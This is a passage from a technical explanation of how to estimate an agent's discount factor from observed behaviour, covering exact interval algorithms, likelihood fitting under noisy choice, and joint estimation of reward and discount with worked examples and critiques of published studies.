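where P_π(s) and P_a(s) are the rows of the two matrices for state s. The first bracket is what the agent gains immediately by following its policy instead of taking a. The second term is what it gains later, after discounting. When the two sum to zero, the agent is indifferent between its policy and one that takes a in state s and is otherwise the same. An interval on which the policy is optimal can therefore end only where one of these expressions reaches zero.

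### The algorithm

Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues turn this into a search for every discount factor at which a given policy is optimal:

1. List the policies that differ from the observed one in exactly one state. With n states and k actions, there are n(k−1) of them.
2. For each of these policies, set the expression above equal to zero and solve for γ. Multiplying out the denominator leaves a polynomial, which may have no solution between 0 and 1, or one, or several.
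3. Test the observed policy at each solution and discard the solution if it fails. Two policies can be equally good at a discount factor where a third policy beats both.
4. Put the remaining solutions in order, with 0 at the start, and test the observed policy at the midpoint of each gap. If it passes, the whole gap belongs to the answer, because optimality cannot change between neighbouring points on the list.
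5. Test a point between the last solution and 1 in the same way, then return the union of all the intervals that passed.

The taxi problem can be used to check the algorithm, starting with the driver who uses action 1 in state 1 and action 2 elsewhere. Each state has one alternative action, so there are three policies to compare. Solving for γ gives 0.79 when the action changes in state 1, about 0.12 when it changes in state 2 and 0.52 when it changes in state 3. The solution at 0.12 fails the test in step 3, because a driver that short-sighted would also prefer action 1 in state 3. That leaves the midpoints 0.26, 0.655 and 0.895 to test. Only 0.655 passes, so the algorithm returns the interval from 0.52 to 0.79, which matches the table.

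The saving over a search through all policies is enormous. With 100 states and 10 actions, there are 10¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies but only 900 that differ from the observed one in a single state. Each polynomial can have about n solutions, so the algorithm may run the optimality test up to about n²k times, and each test takes on the order of n³ + n²k operations. The tests therefore cost on the order of n⁵k + n⁴k² in the worst case, on top of finding the roots of nk polynomials. (The paper prints the second term as n³k², which does not follow from its own counts.)

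High-degree polynomials can rarely be solved exactly, so Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues use root isolation, which confines each root to a small interval of half-width δ. If indifference points lie more than 2δ apart, the algorithm loses at most δ from each end of a true range. This guarantee depends on finding every root, so it is risky to use a method that searches from a starting guess and stops at the first root it reaches.

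The method of Hordijk and colleagues finds the optimal policy at every γ, not just the range of γ that fits one policy. It starts at γ = 0, where the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward, and raises γ until the optimality test is about to fail for some action. It then switches the policy to that action and continues raising γ, repeating this until no further switch occurs before γ = 1. The method is a form of linear programming that uses ratios of polynomials in place of ordinary numbers, so it takes a lot of computation. For a standard car-replacement problem with 40 states, the working table has 32,000 entries, each a polynomial of degree 40.

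### When separate ranges fit the same policy

The taxi driver's policy fits one unbroken interval, but the algorithm returns a union because some policies fit several. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple case. An agent chooses between two branches. The left branch pays 10 immediately. The right branch pays 0, then 50, then −50, so it is worth

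50γ − 50γ².

The two branches are equally good when 50γ − 50γ² = 10, which gives γ = 0.276 and γ = 0.724. The right branch is better between these discount factors, and its value peaks at 12.5 when γ = 0.5. The left branch is better below 0.276 and above 0.724.

A very short-sighted agent goes left because it gives little weight to the reward of 50, which is a step away. An agent with a γ around 0.5 goes right because the 50 is near enough to count and the loss that follows is far enough away to count much less. For a far-sighted agent, the gain and the loss nearly cancel, so it goes left.

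If the agent goes left, its horizon is either below 1.4 steps or above 3.6 steps. The algorithm finds these two ranges by testing γ at the midpoints 0.138, 0.5 and 0.862, of which the first and last pass. Reporting a single interval from 0 to 1, or an average of 0.5, would be a serious error, since going left is worst for the agent when γ is 0.5. If the agent also turns down a reward of 1 now for a reward of 2 one step later, its γ is above 0.5, so only the upper range remains.

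When the choice is between two fixed sequences of rewards, Descartes' rule of signs gives a quick check for whether separate ranges are possible. The number of indifference points is at most the number of times the step-by-step differences between the sequences change sign. Waiting for the reward of 2 instead of taking 1 now gives differences of −1 at the start and +2 later, so there is one sign change and one threshold. In the two-branch choice, the differences are −10, 50 and −50, which change sign twice and so allow two thresholds. Separate ranges are therefore a concern when a gain comes before a loss, as in a shortcut that leads to a later penalty.

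There is no limit to the number of separate ranges of the discount factor γ that can fit a policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik proved that for any even number of chosen points between 0 and 1, some MDP has just two policies that alternate as the unique optimum, switching at exactly those points. Their construction compares a reward of 1 now with a sequence of rewards that is worth exactly 1 at every chosen γ. For switches at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the sequence is approximately 0.90, 1.04, −3.65, 5.21 and −2.60. The rewards have to be finely balanced, and between 0.2 and 0.8 the two policies never differ in value by more than half a per cent. A real agent is unlikely to respond reliably to such small differences, so the theorem is more useful as a warning against assuming a single interval than as a description of common tasks.

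A policy can also be optimal at an isolated discount factor. In another example from Grand-Clément and Petrik, one action ties for best at γ = 0.75 and is worse than some other action at every other discount factor. The algorithm finds that point in step 3, but it returns nothing because the policy isn't optimal at the midpoints on either side. An analyst who gets an empty result can check the points from step 3 before concluding that no discount factor fits.

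### Allowing for a nearly optimal policy

Trained agents are often slightly worse than optimal, and a policy with one poor choice in an unimportant state may not be optimal at any γ. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues therefore extend the method to policies that come within a fraction ε of the best achievable value in every state:

v_π ≥ (1−ε)v*,

where v* is the value of an optimal policy. The calculation starts from the full list of intervals and their optimal policies. Within each interval, it compares the observed policy with the optimal one and solves for the values of γ that satisfy the inequality. The two policies may now differ in many states, so there are several polynomials to check at once, each of degree up to 2n.

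Values change continuously with γ, so a policy stays close to optimal somewhat beyond the interval of discount factors where it is best. Feinberg and He show that raising the discount factor from γ to γ′ changes the optimal value of any state by at most a fraction (γ′−γ)/(1−γ′) of the largest optimal value across states. This bound is 11 per cent for a move from 0.90 to 0.91, but 100 per cent for a move from 0.990 to 0.995.

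The choice of ε can matter as much as the data. For the agent that goes left in the two-branch choice, a tolerance of 10 per cent widens the two ranges to γ below 0.333 and γ above 0.667. At 20 per cent, every discount factor fits, because the right branch is never worth more than 12.5 and the left branch's 10 is exactly 80 per cent of that. The data do not determine ε, so an analyst has to choose it on other grounds, for example by measuring how far the agent falls short of optimal on tasks where γ makes no difference.

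A fractional tolerance also fails when values are negative. If the best achievable value is −10 and ε is 0.1, a policy satisfies the inequality only if its value is at least −9, which even an optimal policy can't reach. In a task that never ends, adding the same constant to every reward leaves the optimal policies the same but changes which policies count as nearly optimal under this definition. A fixed tolerance, v_π ≥ v* − ε, avoids both problems, but the analyst must choose ε to suit the scale of the rewards.

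### Narrowing the range by changing the environment

A second environment with different indifference points can narrow the range, while more recordings of the same policy do not. If the agent has the same γ in both environments, γ must lie in both ranges, so the analyst keeps only their overlap.

Suppose the agent, choosing between 1 now and 2 after d steps, waits when d is 50 but not when d is 80. Waiting 50 steps requires γ above 2^(−1/50), or about 0.986. Refusing to wait 80 steps requires γ below 2^(−1/80), or about 0.991. The horizon is then between 73 and 116 steps. Allowing for choices worth up to 10 per cent less than the best option would widen this range to between 63 and 137 steps.

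An analyst can save trials by always testing a delay near the middle of the remaining range. The threshold horizon in this task is about 1.44 times the delay, so a trial at 63 steps would show whether the agent's horizon is between 73 and 91 steps or between 91 and 116. Finding the longest delay the agent accepts this way takes at most five trials and determines its horizon to within about 1.5 steps.

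The overlap can also be empty. No discount factor fits an agent that waits 80 steps but refuses to wait 50, since the first choice requires γ above 0.991 and the second requires γ below 0.986. In that case the stated rewards are wrong, the agent made a mistake, or it does not discount in the assumed way, and the analyst cannot determine which from the empty overlap alone.

Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues tested this approach in simulation. They fixed the agent's γ at 0.9 and changed the rewards and transition probabilities over 20 stages. At each stage they computed the range of γ that fitted the agent's policy, intersected it with the earlier ranges, and used the result to predict the agent's next policy. They ran the simulation once at each of four sizes.

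| States | Actions | Recovered range for γ | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.90 to 0.90 | about 10 steps |
| 20 | 5 | 0.87 to 0.90 | 7.7 to 10 steps |
| 50 | 7 | 0.87 to 0.91 | 7.7 to 11 steps |
| 100 | 10 | 0.90 to 0.90 | about 10 steps |

All four ranges agree with the true value to the two decimals reported, and none is wider than about 3.5 steps. There is no clear trend with size. Each size was run only once, so the differences in width may be due to which environments happened to arise. The simulation also tested only γ = 0.9. For an agent with γ = 0.99, a range 0.04 wide could run from 0.96 to 1, which covers horizons from 25 steps to infinity, so success at 0.9 is weak evidence of how many environments a far-sighted agent would require.

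Each policy in the simulation fitted a single range of discount factors, which suggests that separate ranges may be uncommon unless someone designs the rewards to produce them. This evidence is weak because the simulation found roots with the Newton–Raphson method, which improves a starting guess and can miss other roots.

### What the method requires

The simulated agent was built to meet the method's assumptions, but a real agent may not meet them. The analyst must know the agent's action in every state, including states it never visits. If a recording of the taxi driver contains no decisions in state 1, the policies for discount factors from 0.52 to 0.79 and from 0.79 to 1 look identical, so the analyst can no longer set an upper limit on the driver's horizon. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues leave partly observed policies to future work. For a small problem, an analyst could compute all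 the discount factor intervals and keep each one whose policy matches the recorded actions.

The method also takes the reward as given, and a mistake in the reward can reverse the conclusion. In the two-branch choice, suppose the analyst believes the final loss is 30 when it is really 50. The right branch then appears to be worth 50γ − 30γ², which equals 10 only at γ = 0.232 within the allowed range. If the agent goes left, the analyst would conclude that its horizon is at most 1.3 steps, although the agent may be very far-sighted.

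Combining environments also requires the agent to find a new optimal policy in each one, with the same discount factor. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues assume that the agent learns faster than the environment changes. A trained network with frozen weights does not satisfy this assumption. If it trained only on 50-step delays and still waits when the delay is 80, it may be repeating what it learned at 50. The problem is smaller if the agent could observe the delay and trained on many lengths, because the delays are then different states of a single MDP, and one policy covers them all.

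Finally, the exact method leaves no room for slips, so data with frequent ones call for a model of noisy choice instead.

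## Fitting the discount factor to noisy trajectories

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or wait ten steps for a reward of 2, and it waits 96 times out of 100. If it always takes the best action, the 96 waits require a γ above 0.933 and the other four choices require a γ below it, so no value fits. A model of noisy choice avoids this contradiction by assigning every action a nonzero probability at each candidate γ. The analyst then prefers the candidates that make the full set of observed choices most probable.

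### The likelihood of a recording

The probability of the data under a candidate model is called the likelihood of that model. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, write the likelihood of a trajectory as the probability of its starting state, multiplied at each step by the probability of the action and the probability of the next state. If the analyst knows the transition probabilities, only the action probabilities depend on γ and the temperature λ. Taking logarithms and dropping everything else leaves

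log L(γ, λ) = Σ log π(a|s) = Σ [Q(s, a) − V(s)]/λ,

where the sum runs over every recorded step of every episode. Q and V are the soft-optimal values for the known reward at that γ and λ. A term is close to zero when the model gives the recorded action a high probability, and strongly negative when it gives the action a low one.

Multiplying all the rewards and λ by the same number leaves the policy unchanged. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) therefore sets λ to 1 and measures rewards in units of λ. This also means that relative rewards are enough to estimate γ. An analyst who knows only that the later reward is twice the earlier one can set them to 2 and 1, and the fitted λ will account for the unknown scale.

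Some published formulas multiply the log-likelihood term for step t by γᵗ. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) uses this weighting to estimate a reward at a fixed γ. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the weighted version is not a normalised probability and equals the ordinary likelihood only at γ = 1. It therefore shouldn't be used to compare discount factors. Suppose the model gives each recorded action a probability of 0.9 whatever the value of γ. Over a long episode, the weighted sum is −1.05 at γ = 0.9 and −10.5 at γ = 0.99. The lower discount factor scores better only because it gives later actions less weight.

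### Computing the profile likelihood

The analyst wants a range for γ and has no direct interest in λ. The usual solution is a profile likelihood, which gives each γ the benefit of its best-fitting λ:

1. Choose a grid of candidate discount factors, spaced evenly in the logarithm of the horizon, such as 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps and so on.
2. For each γ and a trial value of λ, start from a guess at V and apply the soft-optimal equations repeatedly until the values settle.
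3. Compute log L, then vary λ to find the highest value at that γ.
4. Plot these highest values against the horizon, and add more candidates near the peak.
5. Keep every γ whose value lies within 1.92 of the peak. In large samples this gives an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval. (The 1.92 is half of 3.84, the 95 per cent point of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.)

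Economists call this arrangement, an outer search over parameters with an inner solution of the decision problem, the nested fixed point algorithm.

The inner solution becomes slow as γ approaches 1, because each round of updating is only guaranteed to shrink the error by a factor of γ. Reducing the error a thousandfold can take 66 rounds at γ = 0.9, about 690 at 0.99 and 6,900 at 0.999. Policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, needs far fewer rounds, but each one requires solving a system of n linear equations for n states. Stopping once the values barely change can be too early, because at γ = 0.999, values that change by 0.001 per round may still be wrong by 1. An error that is the same in every state cancels when the agent compares actions, so it is better to check that the differences between the actions' values have settled.

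A grid search over γ can take more computation than an optimiser, but it reduces the risk of settling on a local maximum that isn't the best fit. Aguirregabiria and colleagues warn that the likelihood in such models is generally not globally concave. The earlier choice between 10 now and a branch worth 50γ − 50γ² shows how more than one maximum can arise. The branch has the same value at γ and at 1 − γ, so if λ is known, 0.1 and 0.9 have exactly the same likelihood. If these values fit best, an optimiser that starts at 0.2 would return a horizon of 1.1 steps and miss the equally good one of 10.

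### Why γ and λ are hard to separate

In the running example, a soft-optimal agent waits with log odds

(2γᵈ − 1)/λ.

Patience raises the numerator and noise raises the denominator, so a patient, noisy agent can behave like a less patient, more consistent one. These are the predictions for two such agents:

| γ | λ | Waits 10 steps | Waits 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.2 | 96% | 20% |
| 0.95 | 0.062 | 96% | 0.0001% |

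At a delay of ten steps the two are indistinguishable, although one has a horizon of 50 steps and the other 20. Every γ above 0.933 reproduces the 96 per cent exactly if λ is set to (2γ¹⁰ − 1)/3.18, so the profile likelihood is flat from 0.933 to 1. If λ is unknown, the frequency of waiting at one delay therefore constrains γ no more than a single choice by a perfectly consistent agent would.

The second delay separates the two agents because it is beyond both of their indifference points. At ten steps both prefer to wait, so extra noise makes waiting less frequent and can offset extra patience. Both prefer the immediate reward at 50 steps, where extra noise makes waiting more frequent, as extra patience does, so the two can't offset each other. Dividing the log odds at one delay by the log odds at the other cancels λ and leaves an equation in γ alone.

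Researchers who study people and animals face the same problem. *Causal Evidence for the Dependence of the Magnitude Effect* fitted a discount rate and a noise parameter together to people's choices between sooner and later payments, because the share of sooner choices depends on both. *Sequential delay and probability discounting tasks in mice reveal anchoring effects* attributes to decision noise part of what looked like an effect of earlier tasks on the mice's preferences.

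### How much 100 choices at each delay reveal

Suppose the analyst records 100 independent choices at each delay, and the agent waits 96 times at ten steps and 20 times at 50. The best fit is γ = 0.980 and λ = 0.199. Calculating the profile for these invented data gives:

| γ | Horizon | Best λ | Log-likelihood below the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.950 | 20 steps | 0.42 | 36.4 |
| 0.976 | 42 steps | 0.23 | 2.3 |
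| 0.977 | 43 steps | 0.22 | 1.4 |
| 0.980 | 50 steps | 0.20 | 0.0 |
| 0.982 | 56 steps | 0.18 | 1.3 |
| 0.983 | 59 steps | 0.17 | 3.2 |

The approximate 95 per cent interval runs from 0.976 to 0.982, or 42 to 57 steps. The value 0.95, which fitted the ten-step data perfectly, is now far outside the interval. Four times as many choices would roughly halve its width.

Most of this precision comes from the 50-step delay. If the analyst knew that λ was 0.2 but had only the 100 ten-step choices, the interval for the horizon would be 32 to 152 steps, because it would depend on only four refusals. Choices are most informative when the agent is fairly close to indifferent, but estimating λ still requires a mix of delays. Adaptive procedures, such as the one in *Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting*, use the agent's earlier answers to pick the next choice to offer.

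The interval covers only sampling error and assumes that the model of choice is correct. Human data give reason for caution about that assumption. In *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters*, Ballard, Luckman and Konstantinidis (2023) examined 11 models of choice over time, including exponential discounting. They found generally low correlations between parameters estimated for the same person from different sets of choices. A narrow interval from one set of delays is therefore weak evidence that another set would give the same estimate.

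### How the recorded actions were selected

The same trained agent can produce very different recordings, depending on how the software turns its values into actions.

Many systems explore during training but act greedily afterwards, always taking the action with the highest value. A greedy agent might wait every time when the delay is ten steps and never when it is 50. The likelihood then rises towards 1 as λ falls towards zero for every γ between 0.933 and 0.986, so the profile likelihood is flat across that range, which is the same range the exact method gives. An analyst who can run the agent should record sampled actions instead, provided the sampling reflects the agent's values.

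An ε-greedy agent takes the greedy action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks another action at random. It makes mistakes equally often regardless of how much reward they lose, so the soft-optimal formula is wrong for it. In the correct likelihood, γ only determines which action is best, so the profile is a step function that changes only at indifference points. If an ε-greedy agent had produced the 96 and 20 waits, they would support every γ from 0.933 to 0.986, a horizon of 15 to 73 steps, and the soft-optimal fit's range of 42 to 57 steps would be too narrow.

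A subtler difference is in how the agent treats future randomness. In the soft-optimal model, the agent expects to collect the entropy bonus at later steps too, so it favours states that leave it many options. An agent trained without any bonus, whose actions the software then samples in proportion to exp(Q/λ), has no such preference. Rawat and Rust explain that in the economists' model, the bonus stands for the expected benefit of the payoffs that only the agent sees.

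The difference can be large. In a variant of the running example with γ = 0.98 and λ = 0.2, suppose the agent can choose among four equally useless moves at each of the nine steps in the middle of the wait. The bonus then raises the value of waiting from 1.63 to 3.89. The analyst should compute the values to match the agent's training. Noise can also come from errors in a learned critic, which neither version describes.

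### Missing states, dependent choices and estimated transitions

The likelihood method works even when the agent's actions are recorded in only some states. The model predicts a policy for the whole environment, and the analyst scores it only on the recorded actions. Unvisited states still matter because their rewards and transitions affect the value of actions the agent could have taken in visited states.

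Problems arise when the analyst has to estimate the transition probabilities from the same trajectories. Herman and colleagues point out that an expert's demonstrations mostly contain sensible actions in desirable states, so they provide little evidence about where the rejected actions would have led. Errors in the estimated transition probabilities can then distort what the analyst infers about the agent.

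An invented example shows how much an unobserved risk can distort the estimated discount factor. An agent with γ = 0.98 accounts for a 1 per cent risk that each step of waiting will end the episode with nothing. If an analyst records 20 ten-step waits, there is a 13 per cent chance that none of them ends early, in which case the analyst would probably put the risk at zero. The agent would then appear to have a γ of about 0.970 and a horizon of 34 steps instead of 50.

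Herman and colleagues estimate the transitions and the reward together, because the agent's choices carry information about both. They also allow for an agent whose beliefs about the environment are mistaken. This makes γ harder to estimate, because an agent that believes waiting is risky behaves much like one that discounts the future. Independent evidence about the transitions, such as a simulator, helps much more than a more flexible model.

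Multiplying the action probabilities together also assumes that, given the recorded states, each choice is an independent random draw. This is true if the policy depends only on the recorded state, but not if the agent has a memory or if something unrecorded stays fixed for a whole episode. In the extreme case, 100 choices might come from ten episodes in which the agent repeats the same choice ten times. The data would then contain only as much information as ten independent choices, and the correct interval would be about three times as wide as the calculated one. Van der Laan and colleagues treat whole trajectories as the independent units. An analyst can do the same by repeatedly sampling episodes with replacement and refitting γ to each sample. Re-estimating the transitions each time also accounts for their uncertainty. Resampling corrects only the width of the interval, so it does not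 remove any bias that an unrecorded influence causes in the estimate of γ.

### Discount factors close to 1

With delays of 10 and 50 steps, the data barely constrain the horizon of a very far-sighted agent. At λ = 0.2, an agent with a horizon of 1,000 steps waits 50 steps in 98.9 per cent of trials, and one with a horizon of 10,000 steps does so in 99.3 per cent, a difference too small to detect in a hundred choices. The profile stays nearly flat up to γ = 1, so the data support only a lower limit on the horizon. The 1.92 rule is also unreliable when the peak lies at the edge of the permitted range.

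Longer delays solve this. Multiplying both the delays and the agent's horizon by ten leaves γᵈ almost unchanged, so the same number of choices gives the same percentage error in the horizon, even though the interval for γ becomes ten times narrower. Estimating log(1−γ) or the horizon also tends to give a more symmetric interval than estimating γ. In the example above, the limits for γ are 0.0035 below the best estimate and 0.0025 above it, while the limits for the horizon are both about seven steps away. For similar reasons, *Temporal discounting predicts procrastination in the real world* uses questions that cover people's discount rates evenly on a logarithmic scale.

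### Estimating γ without solving for the optimal policy

Solving the decision problem for every pair of γ and λ often takes more computation than any other part of the procedure. Conditional choice probability (CCP) methods, which the economists Hotz and Miller introduced in 1993, avoid this step. The value of an action depends on what the agent does afterwards, and CCP methods estimate that behaviour from the recorded trajectories instead of solving for it.

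The analyst first estimates how often the agent takes each action in each state. For a candidate γ, let R(s, a) be the expected discounted reward from taking a in s and then acting with those frequencies. Let E(s, a) be the expected discounted sum of −log π over the later actions, which accounts for the entropy bonus. The log odds of action a over action b are then

[R(s, a) − R(s, b)]/λ + E(s, a) − E(s, b).

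R and E are solutions of linear equations that do not involve λ, so the analyst solves the equations only once for each γ on the grid. Finding the best λ is then an ordinary logistic regression with one unknown coefficient, 1/λ.

When there are too many states to solve the linear equations, the analyst can use simulation instead, running the agent many times after each action and averaging the discounted returns. The analyst can reuse one set of runs for the whole grid by discounting the recorded rewards at each γ. The runs must extend well beyond the longest horizon on the grid. Aguirregabiria and colleagues caution that such approximations can be seriously biased and that there is no practical way to know by how much.

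The method is simplest when one action ends the episode. Suppose the agent can take the reward of 1 at any step while it waits for the 2. Let p′ be the frequency with which it stops at the next step. The next state is then worth 1 − λ log p′, so the log odds of waiting now are

(γ − 1)/λ − γ log p′.

An agent with γ = 0.98 and λ = 0.2 stops 0.98 per cent of the time when it is two steps from the larger reward and 0.82 per cent of the time when it is one step away. The log odds of continuing are 4.612 at two steps, and −log p′ is 4.808 at one step. With λ known, solving 4.612 = (γ − 1)/0.2 + 4.808γ gives γ = 0.98.

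The method's weakness is its reliance on these frequencies. In 100 visits to the step just before the larger reward, there is a 44 per cent chance that the agent never stops, which leaves log p′ undefined. The theory of van der Laan and colleagues therefore requires every action's probability to stay above some positive minimum. Even when no frequency is zero, imprecise frequencies can bias the estimate in small samples.

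Aguirregabiria and Mira proposed a remedy called nested pseudo-likelihood. The analyst computes the policy that the first estimate implies, substitutes it for the raw frequencies, and estimates again. According to Rawat and Rust, if repeating these steps converges, the result is the same estimate that the full method gets from the action probabilities. An analyst with access to a trained network may not need this remedy, because the network often outputs the action probabilities directly.

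## Estimating the reward and the discount factor together

An analyst who knows neither the reward nor the discount factor has to estimate both from the same behaviour. One agent's policy in one environment is compatible with every γ, so the accuracy of a joint estimate depends on extra assumptions. Published methods restrict the reward to a weighted sum of known features, compare several agents that share a reward, or choose the discount factor that best predicts held-out actions. This last approach estimates something other than the agent's own discount factor.

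### Fitting reward weights and γ by gradient steps

Giwa and Lee (2021), in *Estimation of Discount Factor in a Model-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework*, adapted maximum entropy IRL, a standard method that normally takes γ as given. They write the reward in state s as θᵀφ(s), where φ(s) is a list of known features and θ is a list of unknown weights. The discounted total along a trajectory τ is

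U(τ) = Σ γᵗ θᵀφ(sₜ),

and the model gives each trajectory a probability proportional to exp(U(τ)). The log-likelihood is then the average of U over the recorded trajectories minus log Z, where Z is the sum of exp(U) over all possible trajectories.

The algorithm starts from random values of θ and γ and repeatedly moves both a small step uphill. The slope for θ is the average discounted feature total in the recordings minus the total that the model expects. The slope for γ compares recordings and model in the same way, but uses the quantity

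Σ t γᵗ⁻¹ θᵀφ(sₜ).

Here tγᵗ⁻¹ is the rate at which the weight on step t grows with γ, so the algorithm raises γ when the recorded trajectories contain more late reward than the model predicts. A penalty keeps γ between 0 and 1.

Giwa and Lee motivate the method with a five-state example. From state S1, an agent can go straight to S4 for a reward of 1, or travel through S2 and S3 to S5 for rewards of −8, then 0, then 10. An agent with γ = 0.35 goes to S4. When Giwa and Lee ran ordinary maximum entropy IRL on this behaviour with γ set to 0.9, it returned rewards of 0.5, 5.0 and 9.9 along the longer route and −0.1 for S4. The best policy under those rewards takes the longer route, but the agent went straight to S4.

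The example is weaker evidence against using a wrong γ than it looks, because the assumed discount factor did not force the algorithm's mistake. Under the true rewards, the longer route is better only if −8 + 10γ² > 1, which requires γ above 0.949. At γ = 0.9 that route is worth 0.1, so an agent with the true rewards would still choose S4. The true rewards therefore explain the behaviour at γ = 0.9, but the algorithm returned rewards that do not.

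### Small reported errors and what could explain them

The reported estimates are close to the true values. In a 5 × 5 grid where each move succeeded with probability 0.7, the error in γ was within 0.02 when few states had a reward and within 0.03 when many did. In one trial with a true γ of 0.8, the estimate went from 0.79 with 150 trajectories to 0.80 with 240. In Object-World, a 121-state task where the reward depends on nearby coloured objects, the method estimated γ as 0.45 for an agent whose true γ was 0.45, and as 0.89 for one whose true γ was 0.88. However, at a γ of 0.95, an error of 0.02 in either direction would allow effective horizons, 1/(1 − γ), from 14 to 33 steps.

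Giwa and Lee say that they report "very few experimental results" for brevity. They give individual trials and general statements about the size of the error, but not the failure rate or how much the estimate varies between random starting values. That makes it hard to judge how reliably the method works.

They also acknowledge that different combinations of weights and γ can have the same likelihood, so the estimates are meaningful only if the reward is restricted. A short list of features could restrict it enough, but a separate feature for each state would not, because a reward that can be any function of the state leaves γ undetermined.

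Giwa and Lee suggest looking for a sparse reward, one that is zero in most states. The zero-reward states all have equal rewards, which can be enough to determine γ, as shown earlier. However, the analyst has to know which states have zero reward or have good reason to prefer the sparsest reward that fits.

The likelihood adds another restriction, which has little to do with patience. U discounts from the start of the episode, so rewards near step t have weights of about γᵗ even when the agent has already reached step t. A short derivation made for this explanation shows that, in a deterministic environment, the model therefore gives the choices of a soft-optimal agent whose temperature has grown by a factor of γ⁻ᵗ by step t. At γ = 0.8, the temperature after ten steps is 9.3 times its starting value. In data that followed this model, the speed at which choices became more random would help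 to reveal γ. But the test agents followed a single optimal policy throughout each episode, so their choices did not become more random in this way. The model is therefore wrong for the data it was tested on, and the small errors still need an explanation.

Another result raises the same doubt. In two trials, apparently in the mountain-car task, the method recovered discount factors of 0.55 and 0.95 exactly. In this task an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and it receives a negative reward at every step until it reaches the top. If that penalty is constant and the environment is deterministic, the best policy is to reach the top in as few steps as possible, whatever the value of γ. Optimal agents with γ = 0.55 and γ = 0.95 would behave identically, so no method could tell them apart even if the reward were known. Giwa and Lee solved the task with Q-learning, which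 may have left differences between the two policies, but these would reflect imperfect training rather than a longer horizon.

### Vervet monkeys

Zheng (2023) re-examined this method in the master's thesis *Learning the Discount Factor in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and applied it to wild animals. Zheng corrected several minor errors in the formulation and replaced the calculation of the slopes. The new calculation tracks the probability of being in each state at each step, because each step has its own discount weight.

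Zheng found in numerical tests that the log-likelihood is neither concave nor convex, although Giwa and Lee had argued that it is concave when all rewards are positive. Without concavity, climbing from a single starting point may not lead to the best fit, so an analyst should start the search from many values, or fix γ at each point on a grid and fit only the weights, as with the profile likelihood.

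The data came from a field experiment in which vervet monkeys chose between feeding platforms. Zheng described the reward by the type of food and the distance travelled. For monkeys foraging alone, the fitted model had a high γ and gave reward only for the preferred food. A reward with so few features can't easily be adjusted to compensate for a wrong γ, so the estimate is more credible than one made with a separate reward for every state. The estimate still assumes that only food and distance mattered to the monkeys. A monkey that avoided a platform for fear of predators, for example, could appear to have a different discount factor. There is also no true γ to compare with the estimate, so the evidence for the model is that its predictions agree with the recorded behaviour.

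Competition between two monkeys makes the estimation harder, because a monkey whose rival may take the food first has reason to hurry. Zheng accounted for this by including the rival's actions in the transition probabilities. One version took those actions from recorded frequencies, and another calculated them by assuming that each monkey reasons about the other to a limited depth. The monkeys then seemed to value immediate rewards much as they did when alone, but how they valued future rewards seemed to depend on social rank. This could be a real difference in discounting, or the model could have misjudged how often low-ranking monkeys expect to lose food, since an unmodelled risk of loss looks like impatience.

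### Several agents with one reward

Observing several agents can provide information that observing one agent cannot. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the agents share a reward but have different, unknown discount factors. In one example, intensive care teams may want the same outcome for a patient but differ in how quickly they take the patient off a ventilator.

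The method extends the case that Cao and colleagues studied, in which the discount factors are known. Suppose that m soft-optimal agents act in an environment with n states and k actions, and that the reward depends only on the state an agent enters. For agent i,

λ log πᵢ(a|s) = E[r(s′) + γᵢVᵢ(s′)] − Vᵢ(s).

Once the analyst picks a candidate value for every γᵢ, these equations are linear. There are mnk equations and (m + 1)n unknowns: n rewards shared by all the agents, and n values for each agent. Each additional agent adds nk equations but only n unknowns, so the more agents there are, the more likely the equations are to be inconsistent when the candidate discount factors are wrong.

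The rank of a matrix, the number of its linearly independent rows, can be used to check whether the equations contradict one another. Let Φ be the matrix of coefficients and b the column of observed terms λ log πᵢ(a|s). If adding b to Φ as an extra column raises the rank, no shared reward can produce all the policies at the candidate discount factors. If the rank stays at (m + 1)n − 1, exactly one reward fits, up to an additive constant. If it stays at a lower value, several different rewards fit.

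Yao and colleagues applied this test to every combination of discount factors on a grid with a spacing of 0.01. Their simplest task, the toy domain, has one real decision. The agent can try to go straight to a state with a reward of 10, or first try to visit a state with a reward of 6 or one with a reward of 7. These attempts succeed with probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6 respectively, and a failed attempt leaves the agent where it was. An optimal agent tries for the 10 straight away if γ is below 0.43, tries for the 6 first if γ is between 0.43 and 0.88, and tries for the 7 first if γ is above 0.88.

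With two agents in this domain, every pair of distinct discount factors on the grid was consistent with the two policies, each pair with its own reward. This included pairs in the wrong order, so it was impossible to tell from the policies which agent was more patient. Yao and colleagues then tested the rewards in 100 new environments with random transition probabilities and discount factors. About 40 per cent of the rewards generalised badly, meaning that an agent trained on one of them lost on average more than half of the value it could have obtained.

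With three agents, the grid search ruled out all but the true discount factors in the toy domain and in two larger tasks. Yao and colleagues conclude that having enough agents makes both the reward and the discount factors easier to identify.

### How many agents are enough?

The result for the toy domain deserves some caution, because a count made for this explanation suggests that the policies may not determine the rewards and discount factors. The agent's actions matter only in the starting state, where each policy gives two independent numbers, the log odds of two actions against the third. Two agents therefore give four numbers, and four unknown rewards can match them at any pair of discount factors. Three agents give six numbers, but there are seven unknowns, four rewards and three discount factors, which normally leaves a curve of combinations that fit.

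A grid search can easily miss such a curve. The rank test is exact, so a combination passes only if it lies on the curve. The true values, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.95, pass because they are grid points, but the other points on the curve will usually fall between grid points. An analyst should therefore measure how badly each combination fails and search more finely where the failure is small. Measuring the failure is also necessary with real data, because errors in the estimated action probabilities can make even the true discount factors fail an exact test.

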